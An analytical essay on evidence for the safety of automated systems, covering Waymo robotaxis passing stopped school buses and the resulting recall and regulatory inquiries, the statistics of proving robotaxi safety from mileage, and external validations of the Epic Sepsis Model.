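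Austin ISD had counted 19 violations by 20 November, an average of 1.5 a week since the start of the school year, according to its letter to Waymo, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025). In one, the car drove past the bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road. Koopman suspects there are many more violations in places where buses have no cameras, which is plausible, but nobody outside Waymo has the data to check.

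### The fix and the recall

On 30 October Waymo's Field Safety Committee decided to release a hotfix, an urgent update outside the normal schedule. Waymo validated it and installed it across the fleet in stages between 5 and 17 November. The new software no longer prioritises getting out of a bus's way over staying stopped for it. The update also included other improvements to behaviour around school buses, so a later drop in violations could not by itself show which change had helped.

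A week after the rollout ended, Tanya Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025) whether Waymo had a fix and would file a recall. Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall on 2 December, after looking at how often human drivers pass school buses, and the company filed it on 10 December. Waymo owns the whole fleet and had already updated it, so no car had to go to a garage. The recall put the defect and the remedy on the public record, where others could compare them with later events.

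Austin ISD complained that five violations happened after 5 November, when Waymo wrote to say that it had updated its software. These violations are only weak evidence that the fix failed, because the cars involved may still have been running the old version. NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* dates the latest of the five to 14 November, three days before the rollout ended.

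The violations on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January are much stronger evidence, because by then every car had the update. On 19 December a car slowed but did not stop as an adult and a child crossed in front of it, according to The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows*.

Waymo said that its performance had materially improved. The counts available in January were too small to show whether this was true. The district's total had risen from 19 to 24 by the middle of the month, over five to six school weeks. If violations had continued at the earlier average of 1.5 a week, about eight more would have been expected, and there would have been about a one in six chance of five or fewer. If Waymo had more cars in Austin by then, the improvement per car would be larger than these totals suggest.

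### More than one cause

The fix may well have removed the cause that Waymo found. Several pieces of evidence suggest that there were others.

Waymo attributed 12 citations to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November. Austin ISD alone had counted 19 violations by then, so at least seven were missing from Waymo's list. The Atlanta school system had recorded six cases since May 2025 (*Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?*, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2025). The August release cannot explain any of these cases that happened before it.

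Koopman also objects that the recall describes cars that stop, or start to stop, and then set off again, whereas many of the videos show cars that do not visibly stop or even slow. A car that never slows down has more likely failed to recognize the bus or its signals. According to ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?*, Waymo first said that the car in the Atlanta event had approached from an angle at which the flashing lights and stop sign were not visible. A rule about making way would not fix that perception problem.

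In early December the district lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers for a four-hour test with two of its cars. Waymo said it was collecting data on light patterns and conditions. Engineers would have little need for such data if the only fault were in predicting what buses would do. The district's transportation director said two or three more violations followed the test.

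A team that finds a real cause, fixes it and confirms the fix in testing has good evidence about that cause. To claim that the violations will end, it also needs evidence that the cause accounts for nearly all of them. Waymo could have checked, for each of the 19 Austin videos, whether the new software would have kept the car stopped. It may have done so, but the recall report doesn't mention it.

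### A wrong answer from a remote assistant

Waymo's cars can contact a person in a remote office for advice. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how this went wrong in Austin on 12 January 2026.

At about 7:55 on a clear morning, a school bus stopped on a four-lane street with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles passed the bus, four of them before the assistant replied, but nobody was hurt.

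The November fix did not address this sequence of events. The car had stopped correctly, then moved because a human assistant gave it false information. In this case the safeguard caused the violation, because without the assistant the car might have stayed where it was.

A wrong "No" from the assistant is much more dangerous than a wrong "Yes", because the car may drive past children instead of just waiting a little longer than it needs to. Waymo could keep the car stopped whenever either the software or the assistant indicates that the signals may be active, or ask a second person before the car moves. Both would cause some needless delays, but a stopped school bus normally leaves within a few minutes.

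One wrong answer is not enough to estimate how often assistants are wrong. Suppose they make this mistake once in 200 questions, and the fleet sends them 100 questions a week about buses with active signals. That would cause an average of one violation every two weeks, even if the software never erred. Waymo probably has the records to measure the real rate, by having other people review a sample of the images without seeing the first answer.

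Almost six weeks earlier, in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (3 December 2025), NHTSA had asked Waymo to describe the role of remote assistance around stopped buses and the criteria the software or an assistant uses to decide that a car may proceed. School Bus Fleet reports that a Senate investigation later raised concerns about how self-driving companies use remote assistants.

The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause. It is also examining an event on 14 January, which involved a bus on a special-needs route, and another on 25 March, according to Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026). The board can recommend changes but cannot enforce them.

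### The request for a pause

In its letter of 20 November, Austin ISD asked Waymo to stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Waymo refused. The district's police chief said the company "did not agree with our risk assessment" (WSMV, *Self-driving Waymo vehicles repeatedly passed stopped school buses, officials say*, 2025).

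Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said the November updates had made the cars better than human drivers in this situation, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025). He also cited the fleet's low rate of crashes that injure pedestrians. If both statements are true, a pause would have replaced robotaxi trips with trips by drivers who pass stopped school buses more often and injure more pedestrians. Waymo would also have lost about eight hours of service every school day, including both rush hours.

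Koopman argues that a robotaxi should be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver in each situation, so a good overall record does not excuse a known fault around children. He thinks Waymo should have excluded stopped school buses from its operational design domain until it had solved the problem. He lists narrower measures than a full pause, such as avoiding scheduled bus stops at the relevant times or putting safety drivers in the cars. He adds that Austin ISD has had a bus-tracking app since 2016, so the locations were available.

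The narrower measures seem better. Picardi and colleagues treat an operating restriction as an ordinary response to a failed assumption. Such a restriction is especially useful while engineers are unsure of the cause. Waymo took this approach in 2026 after trouble around construction zones. Its Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving until engineers had identified and addressed the root causes, and the cars began returning to freeways in late June, nine days after Waymo started to update them (NHTSA, 2026).

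In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman asks what criteria a company should use to decide whether to suspend operations when it has proof that its cars are breaking traffic laws. On the day it approved the hotfix, Waymo's committee began comparing the risk with that of human drivers. A limit set before the August release would have been more convincing.

### Violations per encounter

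The figures quoted by Waymo and the school district cannot show whether Waymo's cars are better or worse than human drivers around school buses. Waymo said its cars safely handle thousands of school-bus encounters every week across the United States (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*), but these may include buses that were driving along. The district had 24 violations on film. A fair comparison needs the number of violations per encounter with a bus that has its signals on, for both Waymo's cars and human drivers in the same city.

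A rough calculation shows that whether Waymo's cars did better than human drivers depends on how many stopped buses they met, which is the missing figure. Austin's buses record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year, or about 40 per school day. If each of the 519 buses makes 30 stops a day and meets two vehicles at each stop, there are about 31,000 encounters a day, and drivers fail to stop about once in 780. At 1.5 violations a week, Waymo's cars would match this rate if they met about 1,170 stopped buses a week in Austin. With the 200 cars that Koopman estimates, that is a little more than one bus per car per school day. The cars were clearly better than human drivers if each met three buses a day, but clearly worse if each met only one every three days. Two vehicles per stop is a guess, and with four the cars would need twice as many encounters to match human drivers.

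Koopman instead compares violations per vehicle. Waymo's 24 violations among 200 cars come to 12%, against about 1% for the area's human drivers. But a robotaxi works most of the day, so it covers more miles than a private car. NHTSA's early figures of roughly 2,000 vehicles and two million miles a week imply 1,000 miles per car each week, perhaps four times what a private car covers. Adjusting for mileage would shrink the gap from twelvefold to threefold. Waymo's violations also came from about half a school year, so the gap would be sixfold if the human figure covers a full year. The comparison is a reason to doubt Waymo's claim to be better than human drivers, but it is too crude to refute that claim.

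The district's police also pointed out that about 98% of people who received a citation in the first semester did not receive a second, whereas Waymo kept offending. Koopman concludes that human drivers are more trainable than robotaxis. The 98% figure does not show this, because if about 1% of drivers get a citation purely by chance, about 99% of those cited would avoid a second one even if they had learned nothing. A better sign that people respond to citations is that the district recorded 10,000 to 12,000 illegal passes a year before it installed the cameras, though it may have counted them differently then.

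Some encounters are also more dangerous than others. Children were visible in seven of the 22 videos that The Independent mentions. Waymo argues that its sensors for detecting and avoiding pedestrians kept working while the cars drove past. If so, a slow robotaxi may be less dangerous than a distracted driver at full speed. The absence of collisions is weak evidence for this, because even if each of 24 violations had carried a one-in-100 chance of hitting a child, there would still have been a 79% chance of no collision.

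In its December letter, NHTSA told Waymo to supply the missing number by stating how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus. Waymo probably has at least an estimate, because its engineers could not have found an increased rate without some measure of exposure.

### The regulator's query

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA closed its preliminary evaluation and opened a recall query to examine whether the November 2025 fix was an adequate recall remedy and what caused the later incidents. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Reuters in *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). NHTSA has not found that the fix failed, but it can press for a new or wider recall if it reaches that conclusion.

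According to the opening document, most of the incidents happened after 17 November 2025, the date by which Waymo said every car had the fix. The document lists eight citations from Austin ISD, but the total number of incidents is confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

Most of the incidents came after the fix, but whether the weekly rate rose or fell depends on how long NHTSA counted. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the rollout of the fix ended. Suppose two thirds of the incidents came afterwards. If NHTSA counted until the end of March 2026, about 15 school weeks, the weekly rate rose by a fifth. If it counted until the query opened, about 36 school weeks, the rate halved. Changes in fleet size would alter both results.

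Waymo replies that it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026. This is stronger evidence than its earlier statements. In Austin, where every bus has cameras, about 20 school weeks passed between the end of March and the opening of the query. At the autumn 2025 average, the cars would have had about 30 violations in that time. If the count was zero, the rate is very unlikely to have been above about 0.15 a week, a tenth of the old average. This assumes that the cameras kept working, police reviewed the footage as before, and the cars still drove near school buses as often. The district's records could confirm all of this and would be more convincing than the company's statement.

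To judge the November 2025 fix, NHTSA needs data on encounters and violations from the months when Waymo's cars were still using it. If the cars now run newer software, their behaviour in autumn 2026 is evidence about that version, so even a perfect record since March would not answer NHTSA's question about the earlier fix. EcoloAuto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* reports that Waymo favours further discussion of how recall procedures should apply to self-driving software that companies can update.

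## Robotaxi mileage: how much safe operation proves

When Austin's school district asked for a pause, Waymo cited the fleet's low rate of crashes that injure pedestrians. According to Waymo's safety data page, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, with far fewer injury crashes than human drivers have on the same streets. This is strong evidence about the fleet's average performance over several years, but much weaker evidence about deaths or about the software now in the cars.

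### Miles without a death

Suppose a fleet causes deaths at a constant rate of r per mile, and each mile is independent of the others. The chance of driving n miles without a death is then about e^(−rn). To show with confidence C that the true rate is below r, the fleet has to drive so far that a fleet with rate r would have a clean record with a probability of only 1 − C:

e^(−rn) = 1 − C, so n = −ln(1 − C) / r

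For 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is about 3, so the fleet needs to drive about three times the average distance per death at a rate of r.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, a US research institute, made this calculation famous in 2016. Using the 2013 American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, they found that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. Strigini (2021) equates this to 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour for 12.5 years. The 2025 rate was 1.10 (NHTSA, 2026), which gives 272 million miles. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) estimates that the rate fell to 0.99 in the first quarter of 2026. That raises the distance to 303 million miles, because it takes more driving to show that robotaxis are safer than human drivers when human drivers are themselves safer.

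Waymo has now driven 271.3 million miles, almost exactly the distance in the RAND calculation, but its data page counts fatal crashes only within a category called "serious injury or worse". The company says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths alone. At the 2025 national rate, about three deaths would be expected over that distance, so even if there had been none, Waymo could only just claim with 95% confidence that its cars have a lower death rate than the national average. With one death, the required distance rises from 272 million miles to about 430 million. Showing that the cars are ten times safer than the national average would take 2.7 billion miles without a death.

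The national average is also a poor standard for a city taxi because it includes rural roads and freeways, and the calculation assumes that neither the cars nor the roads change. One of the researchers who revisited RAND's calculation defends it as a best case in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers. If a claim fails even when every mile is counted as relevant, the claim was too optimistic.

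### Adding what the developer already knows

A 95% confidence level in this calculation means that cars as dangerous as human drivers would produce such a clean record only 5% of the time. It does not mean there is a 95% chance that the cars are safer than human drivers. To calculate that probability, engineers must state how likely they thought this was before the driving began, then use Bayes' theorem to update that estimate with the driving record.

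Denney and Pai did this for the taxiing system with a complete curve of plausible values. This is risky for very rare events, because a record with no deaths provides little evidence about the details of the curve, so the answer depends on assumptions nobody can justify. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, propose conservative Bayesian inference instead. The assessor states only a modest belief, such as being 90% sure that the car is at least 100 times safer than a human driver. Infinitely many curves fit that belief, and the method uses the one that gives the least support to the safety claim.

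If nobody has died, the worst curve has two points. It puts 90% of the probability on a car 100 times safer than people and 10% on a car slightly more dangerous than people, which is the hardest kind of unsafe car to detect. The odds that the car is acceptable start at 9 to 1 and must reach 19 to 1 for 95% confidence. The safe car has about a 99% chance of driving 69 million miles without a death, and the unsafe one about 47%. Driving that far without a death therefore multiplies the odds by about 2.1, just enough to reach 19 to 1.

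The prior belief of 90% reduces the driving required by some 206 million miles. An assessor who was only 10% sure at the start would need 476 million miles, more than in the RAND calculation, and the two methods agree at a prior of about 50%. Someone therefore has to justify the 90%, and Zhao and colleagues suggest using simulation results, the record of similar systems, and simple safety monitors that engineers can verify by conventional means. Such monitors might be convincing for a truck in a mine, but dangerous situations in city traffic are often too complicated for a simple monitor to recognize.

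Even a small chance that a new system is unsafe can account for most of the initial risk of using it. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, imagines that 90% of newly certified airliner models have an accident at most once in ten million flights, but the other 10% have one every 100 flights. A passenger on a new model faces a risk of about one in 1,000, nearly all of it from the unsafe 10%. If the model completes 500 flights safely, the risk falls to about seven in a million, because an unsafe model would almost certainly have had an accident by then.

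The method requires many more miles after a failure. With one death, the distance in the 90% example rises from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. This is because the worst curve now puts the 90% on an almost perfect car, and a death is very strong evidence against having such a car. Zhao and colleagues assume that no car can be safer than one death in 10¹⁵ miles. If that limit were one death in 100 billion miles, the required distance would be about 710 million miles. An assessor who uses the method after a fatal crash therefore has to justify the limit as carefully as the 90%, although it hardly affects the distance when there have been no deaths.

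### Letting the fleet grow with the evidence

No company can drive hundreds of millions of miles before it starts a service. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) therefore ask only how likely the fleet is to get through a limited period, such as the next year, without a mishap. A short safe period justifies a longer one, in a process they call confidence bootstrapping.

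Suppose the developers are 92% sure that the car has no dangerous fault, and it then drives a million miles without a mishap. The worst remaining possibility is a fault rare enough to have stayed hidden so far but common enough to appear soon. When predicting the next five million miles, the worst case is a fault that had a 70% chance of causing no mishap in the first million miles and has an 83% chance of causing one in the next five million. The first million miles without a mishap lower the probability of such a fault from 8% to 5.7%. Multiplying by 83% gives a mishap risk of just under 5%, so the developers can be 95% confident that the next five million miles will be free of mishaps. Bishop and colleagues call that distance the confidence horizon.

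A fleet of constant size that has run safely for one year therefore has a horizon of five years. A growing fleet reaches its horizon sooner. If a factory adds cars at a steady rate, the total distance grows as the square of the time, so the fleet reaches six times its first-year distance after √6, or about 2.45, years. Its horizon after one safe year is therefore about a year and a half.

In one of their examples, five vehicles run safely for 24 months, which gives a horizon of ten years if the fleet stays at five. If the maker then starts adding ten vehicles a month, the horizon drops to ten months. If the maker instead adds three a month for the first year and ten a month after that, the horizon never falls below 15 months. A regulator could limit fleet growth by requiring, for instance, a horizon of at least a year, to leave time to react to bad news.

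No safe record exists for the first miles, so the public relies entirely on the developers' 92% confidence. Bishop and colleagues also accept that few people would give a complex learned driver a 92% chance of being free of dangerous faults. They instead use confidence that the fault rate is below some small limit. This works for robotaxis only during early operation, because even an acceptably safe fleet will eventually have accidents, and under the basic model a single accident removes all confidence. The public has sometimes reacted in much the same way. Uber's programme shut down after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian, and Cruise's after one of its robotaxis dragged one.

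### Waymo's crashes compared with human drivers

Injury crashes are much more common than deaths, so they allow firmer conclusions. The table shows Waymo's results to June 2026. The counts are calculated from the differences and percentages that Waymo publishes. The intervals reflect only chance variation in Waymo's count, with the human crash rate taken as known.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected with human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
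|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |

Waymo counts its own crashes, whoever was at fault, from the reports that NHTSA requires. For the human rate, it uses police records and mileage from the same counties, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. Because people do not report every crash, it also assumes that 32% of injury crashes are missing from police records. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries, and even if the true human rate were only half its estimate, three crashes would still mean a 90% reduction. Errors in the human rate are therefore unlikely to account for the serious-injury result, although three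 crashes are too few to measure the reduction precisely.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent study by the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, compared self-driving cars with human drivers from 2021 to 2024. The researchers read descriptions of 736 crashes involving self-driving cars from several companies and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They judged 22% at least possibly reportable. On this basis, Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers. They ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often and were hit from behind 40% less often.

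These judgements are subjective, and the researchers still depended on crash reports and mileage that Waymo supplied. They could not calculate crash rates for other operators, which publish little or no mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage, so it can include every company that reports to NHTSA. But this comparison does not show whether any of those companies crashes less often than human drivers do.

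Insurance claims provide another check because they do not depend on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites an analysis of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than among human drivers generally. Compared with people driving recent cars with modern driver assistance, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so newer cars explain little of the gap. The insurer Swiss Re did the analysis with Waymo, which makes it less independent than the institute's study.

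All of these comparisons use human drivers as the standard, but a safety case also contains the developer's own forecast. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes an approval process in which Waymo assesses the risk that remains with each new deployment. The company calls its road record a validation of that process after the fact, but the data page gives no forecasts to compare with the results. Suppose Waymo had predicted 0.5 injury crashes per million miles. The observed rate is 0.67, so there would have been about 47 more crashes than predicted, far too many to attribute to chance. The cars' injury crash rate would still be 82% lower than that of human drivers, but the engineers would have learned that the simulations they also use to approve the next release were too optimistic.

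### How far one release drives

Waymo combines the miles from all its software releases. It explains that separating them by release would weaken the statistics, and that it wants to compare the service as a whole with human driving. Combining the miles is reasonable for that comparison, but passengers in a robotaxi are using one release, which the company may replace within weeks.

Waymo's total mileage grew by about 51 million miles between the figures for March and June 2026, or roughly four million a week. Its data page does not list how long each software release stays in use, but the release that caused the school-bus violations was in wide use for about nine weeks. If six weeks is typical, a release covers about 24 million miles, around 9% of the distance in the RAND calculation. If no deaths occurred in those miles, Waymo could claim with 95% confidence only that the release's death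 rate is below 12.5 per 100 million miles, a limit 11 times the national average. Reaching 272 million miles with one unchanged release would take about 16 months.

Human drivers would have about five serious-injury crashes in the same 24 million miles, and a fleet with the human crash rate would have less than a 1% chance of having none. The mileage from one release can therefore show that it is safer than human drivers in this respect, but can hardly show whether it is worse than the previous release. If an update tripled Waymo's rate of serious crashes, there would still be a 45% chance of seeing none before the next update.

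Less severe crashes give an earlier warning. At its usual rate, Waymo would expect 16 injury crashes in 24 million miles. An alarm set at 24 crashes would go off by chance for about one release in 25. It would catch a doubling of the rate about 94% of the time, but a 50% rise only about half the time. The record pooled across releases is even less sensitive, because if one release in ten had twice the injury rate of the others, the overall rate would be only a tenth higher.

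Engineers could reasonably object that a new release is mostly the same software, so the old miles should count for something. Zhao and colleagues calculate how much. They start with a version that has driven 69 million miles without a death and has just reached 95% confidence under the 90% prior. The distance the new version needs then depends on how sure the engineers are that it is no worse:

- If they are certain, it needs no further miles.
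- If they are 99% sure, it needs about 19 million miles without a death.
- If they are 80% sure, it needs about 170 million.

At four million miles a week, Waymo would take nearly five weeks to drive 19 million miles. Even with a 1% doubt about each update, it would spend most of a six-week release regaining its earlier confidence. It would also need good grounds for being 99% sure of each update, and the school-bus release makes it harder to claim them.

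More miles on the old version help only up to a point. A very long clean record may mean that the old version was exceptionally safe for reasons that might not carry over to the new one. In the worst case the method considers, this small doubt grows with the old version's record and eventually increases the miles the new version needs. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) reports that later work can get more from old miles when the assessor can also justify some confidence that the software is free of faults.

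### New cities and hidden faults

The same problem arises when a service moves to a new place. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) considers a move to a somewhat easier environment, where 9% of scenarios are adverse instead of 14%. Based only on 200 failure-free scenarios in the new environment, confidence that the service meets its safety target is 84%. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old environment raises it only to about 90%. Even an unlimited number could not raise it much further, because the assessor was only 90% sure that the new environment was no more dangerous than the old one.

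Waymo's results by city show that early evidence of safety can be weak. The data page lists a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes for Atlanta, where the cars had driven 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would have had about two such crashes over that distance, so a fleet no safer than human drivers would have had about a 15% chance of having none. In Los Angeles, where the cars had driven 67 million miles, human drivers would have had about ten, and chance is no longer a plausible explanation for Waymo's lower count.

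An average can also hide differences between situations. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than human drivers would have had, but only 48% fewer front-to-rear crashes, many of which may be other drivers running into the robotaxi. Another contributor to the mailing-list discussion, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, warns that people may object if risk shifts from one group to another, even when the total has fallen. Nobody was hurt in the school-bus violations, so they don't appear in any of the crash counts.

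For such faults, the mileage formula also works with encounters in place of miles. If human drivers illegally pass a stopped school bus about once in 780 encounters, as the rough estimate for Austin suggests, about 2,340 encounters without a violation would show with 95% confidence that a release does better. Two hundred cars that each meet one stopped bus per school day would reach that number in less than two and a half weeks, well before the next release.

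## A sepsis alarm in hospitals

Video from a school bus can show whether a robotaxi drove past while the stop arm was out. A medical alarm is harder to judge, because doctors act on its warnings and may change what happens to the patient. The Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals have used, is a well-studied example.

Sepsis occurs when the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs. It contributes to about one in three hospital deaths in the United States, and early treatment with antibiotics and fluids saves lives. Epic Systems, a maker of medical-records software, released its sepsis model in 2018. The model uses a patient's record to calculate a score from 0 to 100 several times an hour, and it alerts staff when the score reaches a limit the hospital has set.

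The original model is a logistic regression, essentially a weighted sum of its inputs, and Epic says that customers can see the formula. The main difficulty was that hospitals using the alarm relied on two assumptions they could not confirm by reading the formula. They assumed that their patients resembled those at the three organizations whose records Epic had used, and that the score would rise before doctors suspected sepsis.

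### The 2021 validation at Michigan

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) examined 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults at the University of Michigan's medical centre between December 2018 and October 2019. The study counted a stay as sepsis if it met the surveillance criteria of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), or if the patient had a relevant diagnosis code, two signs of inflammation throughout the body and one sign of organ failure, all within six hours. By this definition, 2,552 stays (7%) involved sepsis.

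The table shows how the model performed at Michigan's alert threshold of 6. *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* (Fierce Healthcare) gives the full set of measures.

| Measure | What it means here | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve (AUC) | Chance that a stay with sepsis scored higher than a stay without it | 0.63 |
| Sensitivity | Share of sepsis cases that the model flagged | 33% |
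| Specificity | Share of stays without sepsis that it left unflagged | 83% |
| Positive predictive value | Share of flagged stays that involved sepsis | 12% |
| Negative predictive value | Share of unflagged stays without sepsis | 95% |

An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Epic reported a range of 0.76 to 0.83 in its own documents. The negative predictive value of 95% is only slightly better than a hospital would get by assuming that nobody had sepsis, which would have been right for 93% of stays.

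The model flagged 18% of stays, catching 843 of the 2,552 sepsis cases and missing 1,709. Flagging the same number of stays at random would have caught about 460. Doctors had already given antibiotics promptly in most of those 843 cases. They had not done so in only 183, or about one for every 38 flagged stays.

Michigan's result differs from Epic's partly because they defined sepsis differently. In Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, Karandeep Singh, one of the study's leaders, explained that Epic identified cases from billing codes and set the onset at the time the clinician intervened. According to University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, he did not think Epic had made a mistake in its analysis, but he considered its definition imprecise and not the one that matters to patients.

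Epic replied, in a statement quoted by TechTarget, that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom doctors might otherwise have missed. It also said that Michigan had chosen a low alert limit and had not allowed for the fine-tuning hospitals need to do before using the model. Identifying those 183 patients is a potential benefit, although staff would have had to check many others to find them. Epic's objection to the limit is weaker, because Michigan's limit was within Epic's recommended range of five to eight, a higher one would have missed even more cases, and the AUC does not depend on the limit. Epic had a better point about fine-tuning, since a later study of nine hospitals found that the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common (University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*).

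### The surge in alerts during COVID-19

In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan switched the alerts off because nurses said there were too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) later compared a week of alerts from three weeks before the first COVID-19 case with a week from three weeks after it, at Michigan and three other health systems. The number of patients fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, but daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients who set off an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%.

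The hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, but this explains only part of the rise. Even if none of the roughly 3,500 missing patients would have set off an alert, their absence would have raised the share only to about 14%.

This was dataset shift, because a new disease had changed the mix of patients, but the model had not necessarily become less accurate. The study did not measure accuracy, and many COVID-19 patients were in real danger. Other researchers found that the model distinguished patients with and without sepsis about equally well whether or not they had COVID-19, although the number of alerts differed greatly. A hospital that monitored only the AUC could therefore have seen no problem even if alerts were overwhelming its nurses.

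Counting alerts would have revealed the problem without anyone deciding who had sepsis. In the eight weeks before the first COVID-19 case, the daily share of patients with alerts stayed at 9% or 10%. It reached 15% in the third week after that case, so an indicator with a limit of 12% would have given a warning about a week before Michigan switched the alerts off. Such an indicator shows that the alarm needs attention, but the hospital still has to decide whether to raise the alert threshold, add staff or stop using the alarm.

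### Clues from doctors' own orders

Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at 2:00 and orders a blood culture, a test for bacteria in the blood. She orders antibiotics at 2:30. The model uses antibiotics as an input, so its score rises and triggers an alert at 2:45. At 3:30, a laboratory result completes the formal definition of sepsis. An evaluation that uses every score before 3:30 credits the model with a 45-minute warning, although the doctor suspected sepsis 45 minutes before the alert.

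*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) tested how much this mattered, using 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan between 2018 and 2020. Sepsis occurred in 4.9% of the stays. In 85% of those cases, doctors had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a test for lactate (a sign that tissues lack oxygen) before the patient met the definition of sepsis. The researchers calculated the model's accuracy three times, each time leaving out more of the later scores.

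| Scores included | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged stays with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only before the patient met the definition | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only before the first of those orders as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Of the stays flagged using only scores from before doctors acted, 5% involved sepsis, about the same share as among all stays, so an alert at that stage gave doctors almost no information. Jenna Wiens, who led the work, suspects that some of the model's inputs encode doctors' own suspicion of sepsis, "perhaps unintentionally" (University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors'*, 2024).

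The fall from 0.62 to 0.47 also reflects the fact that earlier predictions use less information. To separate this effect from that of the missing doctors' orders, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used only vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits. Its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51. If the earlier deadline lowered the AUC of Epic's model by the same amount, it accounts for about three fifths of the fall, and the missing orders may account for the rest. The scoring method may also explain why the result was slightly worse than chance. It uses the highest score from each stay, and a patient who stays for days without sepsis has more chances to reach a high score than one whose doctor orders tests within hours.

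In *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that other organizations had studied the same model in clinical use and published positive effects on patients. One of those studies reported 44% lower odds of death from sepsis in hospital after staff began to receive alerts. This is relevant because an alarm could help by prompting a busy team to act on a suspicion it already had. But the study compared patients before and after the alerts were introduced and used billing codes to identify sepsis. If the alarm made staff record more mild cases, the death rate would fall even if no additional patient survived. Another study found that the alerts did not lead to earlier antibiotics.

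### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many decision trees and uses 66 inputs, and each hospital can retrain it on local records. It is harder to interpret than the original formula but much more accurate.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the original and retrained versions in 227,091 visits at four health systems. The retrained version passed the kind of test the original had failed, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92 depending on the health system, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. Using only scores from before doctors acted lowered the retrained version's range slightly, to 0.80 to 0.90.

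The four systems had to set the alarm at very different scores to catch 60% of cases, from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory in Atlanta, so a hospital cannot copy another's setting. The 60% excludes patients who developed sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available, because the model is unreliable without one. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan, so the alarm would catch about 42% of all cases there.

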